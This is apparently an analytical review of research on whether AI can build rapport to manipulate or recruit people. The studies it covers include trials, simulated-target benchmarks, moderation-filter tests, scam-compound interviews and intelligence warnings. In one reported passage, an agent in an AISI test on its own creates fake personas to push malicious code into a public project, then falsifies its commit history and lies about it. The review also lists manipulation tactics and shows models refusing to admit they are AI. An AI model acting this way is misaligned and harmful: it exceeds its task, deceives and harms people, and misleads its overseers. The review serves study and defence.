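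Both trials suggest that memory does little to make people feel closer to an AI, but I would not expect this to hold for a model posing as a person. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many people are used to chatbots that forget. They expect other people to remember what they are told. The engineer would not have stayed friends with a stranger who asked him every morning what he did for a living.

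### ChatGPT every day for a month

In the other four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked).

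Their main measure of attachment was emotional dependence, meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. It started low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made some people lonely, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so changes that affected everyone might have had other causes.

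Fang and colleagues' findings on personal conversation seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues. Talking about personal matters increased people's reliance on the AI in Kirk and colleagues' British trial, but in this one, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The comparison groups may explain the difference, because the British trial compared personal conversation with debating government policy, while people in this trial's comparison group were free to discuss their own lives. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for time spent talking to the AI, which is risky when the assigned topic affects that time. People with a free choice of topic talked for 6.0 minutes a day and those with personal topics for 5.1, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect or introduced a bias.

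Surprisingly, people who spoke to the chatbot became less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time, although this advantage faded with heavy use. If text creates at least as strong a bond as voice, evaluators who test only text may not be underestimating attachment by much, though a voice could still make a false persona more believable.

### From attachment to a request

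The four trials fall into two groups that don't quite meet.

| Trial | People | Contact | Knew it was an AI | What the AI tried to get from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | 7 days | No | An app installation on the last day |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Weekdays for 4 weeks | Yes | Changes of opinion and donations, with most results still to come |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Yes | Nothing during the daily conversations |
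| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Yes | Nothing |

Only Gressel and colleagues gave the AI a false identity and a hidden aim, then tested whether the friendship helped it achieve that aim. The larger trials measure attachment much better, but their published results don't show whether anyone could exploit it. Akbulut and colleagues came closest, with a task after the last session in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalized AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. This is mildly reassuring about gullibility, but people who reject an AI's bad ideas could still do it a favor if they see it as a friend.

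Every week, Kirk and colleagues' participants also talked with the AI about a moral dilemma, about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether they would continue with the study. The researchers are saving these results for another paper. Because they assigned the warm and cold versions at random, larger donations from people who talked to the warm version would show that warmth makes people more compliant. The conversations about continuing might show whether an AI can keep people from leaving.

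Even if a warm model raised donations, it would be hard to tell whether attachment was the reason. People might give more because they have grown fond of the model, because it flatters them, or because it sounds more enthusiastic about the charity. If fondness is the reason, the effect of warmth should be small in the first week and grow as people become attached. If the effect is as large in the first week as in later weeks, the relationship probably isn't the cause.

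It is equally uncertain whether attachment leads people to disclose more. Closeness and disclosure rose together in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, but people may share more because they feel close, or feel close because they have shared. Both may also increase as people get used to the AI. The researchers recommend checking whether closeness on one day predicts disclosure on the next, after accounting for how much the person was already disclosing. That would show which tends to come first, though a third factor, such as a bad week at work, could still increase both. None of the larger trials gave participants a secret or any reason to keep one, so even a clear link would apply only to things people don't mind an AI knowing.

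The trials also don't show how long a relationship has to last before it is useful. Gressel and colleagues made their request on the seventh day because that was when the trial ended. In one trial, closeness was still rising on the fifth day. In another, sadness at parting was still rising in the fourth week, while enjoyment of the warm versions was falling. A recruiter who waits might therefore find the target more attached but less interested. None of the four trials compared people who received a request on the first day with people who received the same request after a week or a month.

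## Tests with simulated people and automated judges

Comparing early requests with late ones would take a month with hundreds of human participants, but it might take an afternoon with simulated people. One language model plays the operator, a second plays the target, and a third, called the judge, scores the transcript. Evaluators can rerun the same conversation with a different operator, which they can't do with a real person because the person would remember the first attempt. They can also simulate targets whom no ethics board would let them approach, such as someone recently bereaved. Nobody gets hurt because the targets aren't real, which is also the method's main weakness.

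### Scoring one dialogue

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has an unusually detailed scoring scheme. The tested model plays an AI assistant with a hidden goal, and GPT-4o plays a person who wants advice. After four turns, GPT-4o also judges the conversation, scoring each of 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a total out of 150. It also rates, from 0 to 1, how well the simulated person kept to their own judgment.

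In an invented example, a retiree asks whether to put his pension savings in a bank deposit or a riskier investment product. The assistant's hidden goal is to get him to choose the riskier product.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Praises his good sense before it knows much about him | Flattery | 2 |
| 2 | Cites a record of steady returns without any source | Fabrication | 6 |
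| 3 | Hints that the terms may soon get worse | False urgency | 3 |
| 4 | Suggests that he consult it, not his bank, before deciding | Dependency | 4 |

The total is 15, from 4 of the 15 strategies. The retiree began by ruling out any loss and ended by saying he could live with a small one, so the judge might rate his resistance at 0.5.

The judge also reads the assistant's private reasoning, which the retiree never sees. If the assistant planned the praise to win him over, the instructions require a score of at least 1, even for mild praise that could score 0 without such a plan.

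The total doesn't show how serious any one strategy was. An assistant that showed a faint trace of all 15 strategies would also get 15, without inventing anything as serious as the record of returns. The scheme also doesn't measure disclosure, so the scores stay the same if the retiree mentions how much he has saved and where. To measure elicitation, an evaluator could put a list of facts in the target's instructions, as psychologists do in the Scharff experiments, and count how many the operator learns.

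### Human-like behavior and manipulation

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that counts how often a model shows 14 human-like behaviors. Some are claims the model makes about itself, such as having emotions, a body or a childhood. Others help to build a relationship, such as showing empathy or calling the user a friend. Many of the 14 behaviors contribute to rapport, but some, such as saying "I," aren't suspicious.

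The researchers wrote 960 opening messages and had a simulated user continue each conversation for five turns with each of four models from 2024. Judge models from three companies rated every reply three times for 13 of the behaviors, producing more than half a million ratings for each tested model. A program counted the pronouns. The researchers counted a behavior as present if at least two of the three judges found it. All four models had similar profiles, with relationship-building behaviors the most common.

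For 9 of the 14 behaviors, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed those appearances. But this doesn't show that models become friendlier during a conversation. Even a model with a constant 10% chance of mentioning a childhood in each reply would first mention one after the first turn in about 76% of the five-turn dialogues where it mentions one at all.

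To check the test against people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviors and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the first version 4 and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the judges are counting something people notice. It is weaker evidence that the test could rank ordinary models, which differ much less than these two versions. The ratings also don't measure whether participants trusted the model or would do what it asked, since a person can find a chatbot very human without doing either.

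CogManip comes closer to measuring harm. Yue and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, purchases and life plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was about as capable as those four, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. Flattery and pretended neutrality were among the most common strategies. In 13,000 dialogues, no model flatly denied a fact that the user had described.

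These scores are a poor guide to what the models would do without being asked. Yue and colleagues gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user, labeled as his vulnerabilities. They also told the simulated user to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a vulnerability, so his resistance score partly measures how well GPT-4o, which plays him, follows that instruction.

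Across 65 averages (13 models in 5 kinds of scenario), higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance scores (correlation −0.89). This may be weaker evidence that the manipulation worked than it appears, because the same judge gave both scores in the same reading. A judge that has just listed six manipulative tactics may be more likely to conclude that the user gave in. Separate judges, one of them given only the user's messages, would be a better test.

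Human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each annotator scored, the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.459 with the annotators' totals, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Yue and colleagues cite the very small p-value as strong support for the judge, but the p-value only shows that the correlation isn't zero. Google DeepMind's researchers were more careful with their judge and used it only in the domain where they had checked it against people.

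The judge may also report manipulation where there is none. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's independence, its scores for dependency and emotional blackmail fell, but its score for pretended neutrality rose. A judge looking for a hidden plan could easily score real neutrality as pretended, and this judge's instructions encourage that error by warning it not to give a zero lightly. AnthroBench gave its judges nearly the opposite instructions, telling them to take each statement at face value and draw no inferences. Two such judges could score the same transcript very differently, so a score means little unless the evaluator also publishes the judge's instructions.

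### Becoming someone's only support

A recruiter benefits if the target stops confiding in anyone else. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measures whether a model encourages such isolation. Replies are scored from 0 (directs the user toward other people) to 6 (presents the model as the user's only support). The scale deliberately excludes warmth, since an affectionate model can still suggest calling a sister and a curt one can imply that nobody else understands.

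Human raters' agreement was 0.82 on the clearest examples (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but about 0 on ordinary replies in the middle of the scale. "I'm here for you" may be harmless to someone with many friends but harmful to someone with none, and raters can't tell from the words alone which person is receiving them. Chen also showed two judge models 84 of these mid-scale replies, first alone and then with the entire conversation, and the added context didn't make the judges agree more.

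Only the extremes of the scale can therefore support strong conclusions, and Chen's main experiment uses them. Chen first used instructions to make a model either encourage dependence or keep its distance, then replaced these with generic instructions and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two versions stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. Deleting the messages that had shifted the model's stance undid the shift, but continuing the conversation did not. A reviewer who read only the current instructions and the latest reply could therefore miss why the model behaved as it did.

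This persistence reached full strength within about six turns and grew no further, unlike a deepening friendship. The experiments used small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had no human participants, so they show that a model can get stuck in a role, but not that anyone would come to depend on it.

Chen also found that when a user shared an experience and invited the model to share one too, one model invented a past for itself, including pets and a recent breakup, in nearly 40% of turns. A single instruction not to claim a past cut this to about 1%. Invented pasts are much easier to score than dependence, because any story a model tells about its childhood is false.

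### Do simulated people behave like people?

The obvious way to measure rapport with a simulated target is to ask it how much it trusts the operator. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answer is a valid measure of trust. The researchers tried about two dozen ways of building trust between two copies of the same model, including three turns of friendly chat, a prewritten conversation, and instructions that described a long collaboration. They then measured trust using a psychological questionnaire, games in which one model could invest money with the other, and how often a counterargument changed a model's answer.

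The questionnaire results had either little correlation or a strongly negative one with the results of the behavioral tests. In the negative cases, the methods that most increased stated trust tended to have the least effect on behavior. The researchers suspect that models report trust partly to please whoever is asking. A simulated target may refuse to give the stranger the test report after saying it trusts him completely, or hand it over despite sounding wary.

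Friendly chat made the models easier to persuade, even though the counterarguments were word for word the same. This is one of the few direct tests of whether rapport makes an argument more persuasive. But the control condition had no earlier conversation, so some of the effect may come from having any text before the argument. A control group that first discussed an impersonal topic, such as bus timetables, would have shown whether it did.

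Simulated targets can also be far too easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or that it was false. Against an ordinary simulated target, it ranked second of six persuaders, ahead of four leading models. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved the target's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5, starting from the same belief, moved it by less than one.

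The researchers built another target in which a separate program tracks the probabilities of the main belief and several related ones. The program updates these probabilities after each message, and the language model mostly puts the result into words. Against this target, the repeated sentence ranked last among the persuaders. The ranking therefore depended on which target was used, which is a serious problem for any test that uses only one.

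A judge model scored the belief-tracking target's conversations at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary target's. But when Moore and colleagues compared the targets' final beliefs with those of actual people who had started from similar views, the two kinds of target were almost equally accurate. There is still little evidence that simulated people change their minds as real people do, even when they sound human.

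*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used records of real changes of mind from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI also drew on. Eight models played the author of a post and decided whether a reply had changed their view. Half of the replies had changed the real author's view, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right about 59% of the time and the worst 54%. The study didn't test whether people would do better, and they might not do much better at predicting a stranger. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A test with a simulated target would therefore probably underestimate how persuasive an operator is if they rely on sympathy, as romance scammers do.

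Customer-service tests provide the most direct comparison of how simulated and real people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The best simulation scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of complaining. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing people.

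A simulated target that volunteered everything in its first message would make a test of elicitation useless, because the worst operator would learn as much as the best. How accurately a model imitates a person may also depend on whom it is imitating. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulations least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

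A simulated person who talked exactly like a real one would still lack most of what makes a target hard to recruit. For example, a simulated engineer has no job to lose, and his secret is a line in the model's instructions, so he keeps it only as well as the model follows them. He doesn't get bored with the stranger, go on vacation or mention the stranger to a colleague unless someone has written that into the simulation. Six weeks of simulated contact also take only a few minutes. An evaluator can tell the model to act tired or frightened, but the result would then depend on the evaluator's own guess about how much tiredness and fear matter.

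Simulated targets also can't show whether people realize how much they have revealed, because a model has access to the transcript when it answers and a person has to rely on memory. Without the transcript, the model would lose information too, but there is no reason to expect it to lose the same things a person would forget.

Simulation is more trustworthy for questions about the operator, because the target only has to keep the conversation going. It can show whether a model contradicts its own persona in the fourth week, asks about the component too early, or stops helping once its purpose becomes clear. The evaluator can also repeat the test with several targets. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their test with three models playing the user and with both needy and skeptical personalities, and the order of their main categories of behavior stayed the same.

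### Why message filters missed the romance scams

Companies also use automated judges to block harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on model-written dialogues, with 250 of each type. Human experts checked a sample of the romance-baiting dialogues for realism. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
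|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0%, all mistaken | 18.8%, all mistaken | 1.6%, all mistaken |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard 3 did well on tax scams because their messages contain threats and urgent demands for money. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam. Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but it did so because of innocent remarks, such as affectionate teasing that it misclassified as harassment. A long conversation is more likely to contain at least one such error, and the romance dialogues ran for seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day. If each had about 280 messages, one false alarm in every 1,350 messages would be enough to flag 19% of the dialogues.

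The dialogues ended before anyone asked for money, so a more sensitive filter wouldn't help. Gressel and colleagues propose looking instead for patterns across the whole conversation, such as unusually fast growth in intimacy followed by talk of finance.

A judge can do that only if it is given the whole sequence. An operator may change apps or accounts partway through, and in scam compounds a senior worker takes over from the person who built the trust. The company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never see the request for money. Even with a full transcript, the judge would need a record of when each subject came up and who raised it. Chen's experiment suggests that more text alone may not make a judge's verdicts more consistent.

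An automated judge would also have to tell scams from real friendships, which are far more common. Suppose one long, friendly conversation in a thousand is a scam, and the judge catches 90% of the scams while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 scams and 999 innocent conversations, so about 11 of every 12 flags would be false. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a private warning to the user, but not if the company closes accounts.

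The operator's instructions to the model may be more revealing than the messages. Gressel and colleagues asked three commercial models that had been instructed to pass as human whether they were AI. They asked each model five versions of the question 20 times, and no model ever admitted it. A company that runs the model can see such an instruction weeks before the conversation turns to money. The instruction proves little by itself, because novelists and game designers also ask models to play people. The company also sees nothing if the operator runs an open model on his own computer.

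Elicitation would be even harder to catch, because the conversation need never mention money or include anything that looks like a request. In a test, the evaluator gives the judge a list of the engineer's secrets. A filter on real conversations has no such list, so it can't distinguish a conversation that reveals a confidential component from one in which two people are just complaining about their suppliers.

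## What is known from scams, intelligence services and agents in use

Evidence about how criminals and spies use language models comes from people who have worked in scams, the companies whose models were used, and governments, since tests with simulated targets can't show it. None of these people or organizations saw an operation from first message to final result, and several had reasons to exaggerate or downplay the problem.

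### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues, who also ran the seven-day trial, interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most as victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

They described a process much like the recruitment cycle. Low-level workers start conversations with "wrong number" texts or through dating profiles. In the first few exchanges they have to find out each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. Based on the answers, the team drops people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts. The workers spend weeks or months befriending the rest, then pass them to a manager, who gets them to invest. Most of the elicitation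 therefore comes before the friendship, because the scammers use it to choose whom to befriend. An evaluator could test this skill by including some targets who aren't worth pursuing and recording how soon the model drops them.

The paper's abstract states that 87% of scam labor consists of conversational tasks that a model could readily take over. That figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Former workers sketched its floor plan, and HR employees confirmed the staffing numbers. About 260 people handled the early conversations, and the other 40 or so did everything else, including the final stage, management, money laundering and the computer systems. This is good evidence about one division, but the researchers identified more than 500 suspected scam sites, and the others may be organized differently. The headcount also doesn't measure whether a model could do the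 conversational work.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations. They routinely used it to polish drafts to suit a persona, translate, and draft replies from a pasted chat history. Their bosses had forbidden Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as having one worker use a model to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam in which a model handled the whole trust-building stage by itself.

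The result held for all 34 interviewees, but they weren't a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so several may have worked in the same compounds, and people whom no charity had reached were less likely to be included. A syndicate's AI specialist also has a professional interest in believing that the AI works. One such specialist said it saved time and made scripts more convincing. That may well be true, but the interviews include no figures on whether victims paid more after the workers began using it.

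### Why people still ask for the money

Across all 145 interviews, insiders said that senior specialists take over to extract large sums. This stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to read the victim's mood and improvise when she resists. He also has to run the fake investment platform, where he shows her invented profits, allows a few small withdrawals to win her confidence, and later demands fees to release the rest.

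The syndicates don't trust their junior workers to close the deal any more than they trust AI to, and they had the same rule before anyone used ChatGPT. The rule shows how much this stage matters to them, but it is very little evidence of whether a model could do it.

For the earlier stages, the main obstacle was price. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model through its API, the interface that lets programs use it. This claim probably rests on the word of a few managers and technicians, since most low-level workers would never have seen an API bill. Compounds keep labor cheap by coercion. They threaten workers who miss quotas and charge so much for basic amenities (and, in one man's case, for "breathing seaside air") that people can't pay off their debts.

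If the claim is right, the lack of fully automated scams in 2025 is weak evidence about what models could do, since a syndicate has no reason to use even an excellent model if a captive worker costs less. Automation could then spread without better models if API prices fell or police raids made compounds more expensive to run. Partly for these reasons, Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable, but their evidence doesn't support that much confidence. They also expect people to keep handling the final stage, so by "full" they seem to mean everything up to the request for money.

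### What OpenAI saw in its customers' accounts

OpenAI's reports about accounts it has banned largely agree with the interviews. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them fitted AI into their existing methods and used it for simple tasks such as translation. A few used it more ambitiously. One network pasted in messages from its targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as a fake investment expert. Another invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts, all controlled by the scammers, were discussing their investments. The scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in one block.

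Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities," according to WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*. Whether he is right depends on whose capabilities we mean. Machine translation greatly increases what a worker can do if he doesn't speak the victim's language, but his bosses could have found someone who does, so the model only saves them labor. An uplift study that recruits individual novices would measure the worker's larger gain and could easily overstate how much a well-staffed syndicate benefits.

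By early 2026, at least one scam operation had automated part of its conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men. Men who clicked on an ad reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram. There, automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT continued the flirtation. A "mentor" then gave the men a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment than the last, a form of commitment escalation. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to get from him at the end.

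The scammers had therefore automated first contact and some of the trust-building, while people still pressed for the money. But the chatbot may not be why the scam worked. OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason people engaged, and it found that AI-written content did not seem to be decisive in its other cases either.

The harm is hard to estimate. OpenAI first says the network likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, but later explains that the scammers' own messages suggest they were interacting with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI can't verify these claims. Many people who talk to a scammer never pay, and workers who report to a violent employer have a strong incentive to exaggerate their results. OpenAI's own figures also need checking, because it converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth about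 $1,200 at the time.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network whose workers used the model in long romantic conversations under false identities. The same accounts held records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. The network was evidently still using forced labor alongside language models, which fits what the interviews suggested.

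These scammers also told victims to keep the conversations secret. In a different scheme, fake law firms that offered to recover stolen money used ChatGPT to write bogus confidentiality agreements meant to discourage people from seeking outside help.

Only one of these operations resembles espionage. People who were probably in mainland China used ChatGPT to draft English emails from supposed employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company. The emails were addressed to state-level US officials and policy analysts working in business and finance. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that they offered paid consultations. Jun Wei Yeo's fake consultancy used a similar approach. The same people also asked ChatGPT about face-swapping software and the locations of federal buildings. The drafts don't show that anyone sent the emails, or that an official replied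 and became friendly with the sender.

OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service. A user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and he apparently went ahead without it. His organization also ran other models on its own computers. A few of the Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, and OpenAI probably catches careless users like these more often than careful ones.

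OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it catches criminals and that its models give them little they didn't already have. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This may be true of the scams it recognizes, but any it misses would lower the ratio.

### Virtual recruitment

In March 2026, the FBI (2026) released a video interview with Roman Rozhavsky, the head of its counterintelligence and espionage division. Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a law firm's summary of the video, reports that foreign officers now approach Americans through AI-generated personas and online consulting companies. They first ask for harmless research papers and later for secrets, as in the Five Eyes bulletin.

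Rozhavsky called this "virtual recruitment." He said that intelligence officers can use AI to automate the conversations, and that AI removes the language mistakes that once gave them away (Citizen Portal, *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers*, 2026).

His remark about automated conversations is the closest any official in these sources comes to confirming that spies use models to talk to people for them, but it is weak evidence. An AI wrote Citizen Portal's article and misspelled Rozhavsky's name, and Steptoe's summary doesn't mention the remark. Even if the article is accurate, it reports only that officers *can* automate conversations. It doesn't give a number of cases or an example of a person who told a secret to a machine.

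The best-documented case involves a much more modest use of AI. In June 2026, federal authorities seized 13 websites belonging to fake consulting companies, the earliest dating from November 2023. The Justice Department says the recruiters used AI-generated photographs, stolen identities, generous payments for reports, encrypted apps and pressure to supply "insider" information. Its list of methods doesn't include conversations run by AI. The recruiters deny that any foreign government was involved. The government made its case in a seizure warrant affidavit, which only has to show probable cause.

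The FBI made its video to get people to report suspicious offers, and such a warning is more useful if it errs on the side of alarm. Citizen Portal quotes Rozhavsky as saying that anyone who asks you to write a white paper or consult is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents." That can't be true of most such requests, because ordinary companies pay specialists for advice every day. Steptoe may also have a reason to stress the threat, since it sells legal advice to companies worried about trade secrets. But the FBI may know of cases it can't discuss in public, so the threat could also be worse than the video suggests.

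The authorities depend heavily on targets to come forward. A US Air Force analyst quoted in the Air Force Test Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DoD employees* doubts that investigators can solve the problem, because it is too broad and searching for it would intrude too far on people's privacy. The analyst calls self-reporting "the most powerful weapon we have." But people report only what they notice, so reports might even fall if AI made recruiters better at elicitation.

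### An agent that invented its own supporters

In the cases so far, people chose to deceive someone and used a model to help. In July 2026, a model used deception without being asked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. The project's maintainers would have to approve the change.

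The agent looked up the maintainers, created several fictitious people, and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent had these people endorse its work and planned the timing so they would seem independent. When a member of the public pointed out the malicious code, the agent rewrote the record of its earlier changes and said the code was there by accident. The agent never got the code approved.

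These endorsements are an example of social proof, the tactic behind the crowd of fake investors on WhatsApp. AISI dates all the unsanctioned activity to a four-day period, and the agent relied on pressure and fake consensus instead of rapport. The episode is good evidence of propensity, because the agent began manipulating people without being told to, but it provides only one data point on efficacy, a failed attempt.

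AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. They were very unevenly distributed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs behind the 21% figure influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and not all of them involved deceiving people. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a given run. To estimate that chance, an evaluator needs runs that can't communicate with each other.

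In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the task. This explains part of the behavior, but in other runs an agent behaved similarly even though it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to contact people, because it had assumed their alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary. AISI also can't yet determine to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its evidence of the agent's thinking includes summaries written by a smaller model, which may leave things out.

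AISI has a reason to emphasize this incident, because it exists to find dangerous behavior, but also a reason to stress how unlike ordinary use the test was, because its own mistakes let the incident happen. It has published its mistakes and its doubts, and says it intends to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the case. Earlier incidents may have gone unnoticed, since AISI caught this one through general security monitoring. It has begun searching about 40,000 older test records for similar behavior.

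### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign of AI influence in politics, though it should be visible by now if AI persuades people as well as the experiments suggest. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. None of the five foreign influence campaigns that OpenAI described in its first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

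The election result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many things affect an election and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. AI-made ads are also one-way messages, whereas the laboratory results come from conversations.

Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. He attributes the difference between laboratory and real-world results mostly to attention, since participants in experiments have agreed in advance to listen.

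Simon similarly argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, winning over one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

Combined, the chatbot figures imply that 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters stayed for at least an hour. A rate that low won't swing many elections and is almost certainly too low for a spy who needs one particular engineer, but a scammer could still make money from it.

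Spies can get around the problem of getting a target's attention by having targets come to them. Someone who answers a job advertisement has already given the recruiter his attention, his resume and a reason to keep writing. The fake dating agency did much the same with its ads. Attention is therefore a serious obstacle for an operator who approaches strangers, but a smaller one for an operator who can wait for people to apply.

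A covert field trial on Reddit suggests that AI persuasion also works outside the laboratory. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on ChangeMyView. Their accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors grade the same model's arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile, though the two figures measure different things. The Reddit accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counselor. Ethics boards rarely allow such deception, so ordinary experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could do. However, the forum's users had come looking for an argument, so the accounts' success may not carry over to people who had not.

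Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects. He defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, and his best guess is that current AI's skill at it falls between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Tadepalli makes a narrower claim, limited to politics and social media, so his evidence has little direct bearing on private recruitment, which produces no polls or public posts.

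A little arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Let *d* be the chance that, if AI were having a large effect, someone would have noticed by now. If nobody has noticed one, then

new odds that the effect exists = old odds × (1 − d)

This assumes that nobody would report an effect that wasn't there. For elections, *d* might be 0.8, and the odds would fall to a fifth of their earlier value. For one-to-one recruitment, where a successful operation stays secret, *d* might be 0.1, and the odds would hardly change. Both values are guesses. Whatever the value of *d*, silence can't raise the odds, so it isn't evidence that AI recruitment is going on undetected.

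Scams should be easier to study than espionage because the victims lose money, and many of them eventually realize it. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. This is strong evidence that scammers can defraud some people by slowly befriending them over text. The estimate doesn't show that AI makes the scams more effective, because human workers were running them before they had ChatGPT, and the total doesn't separate out the victims whom a model helped to deceive.

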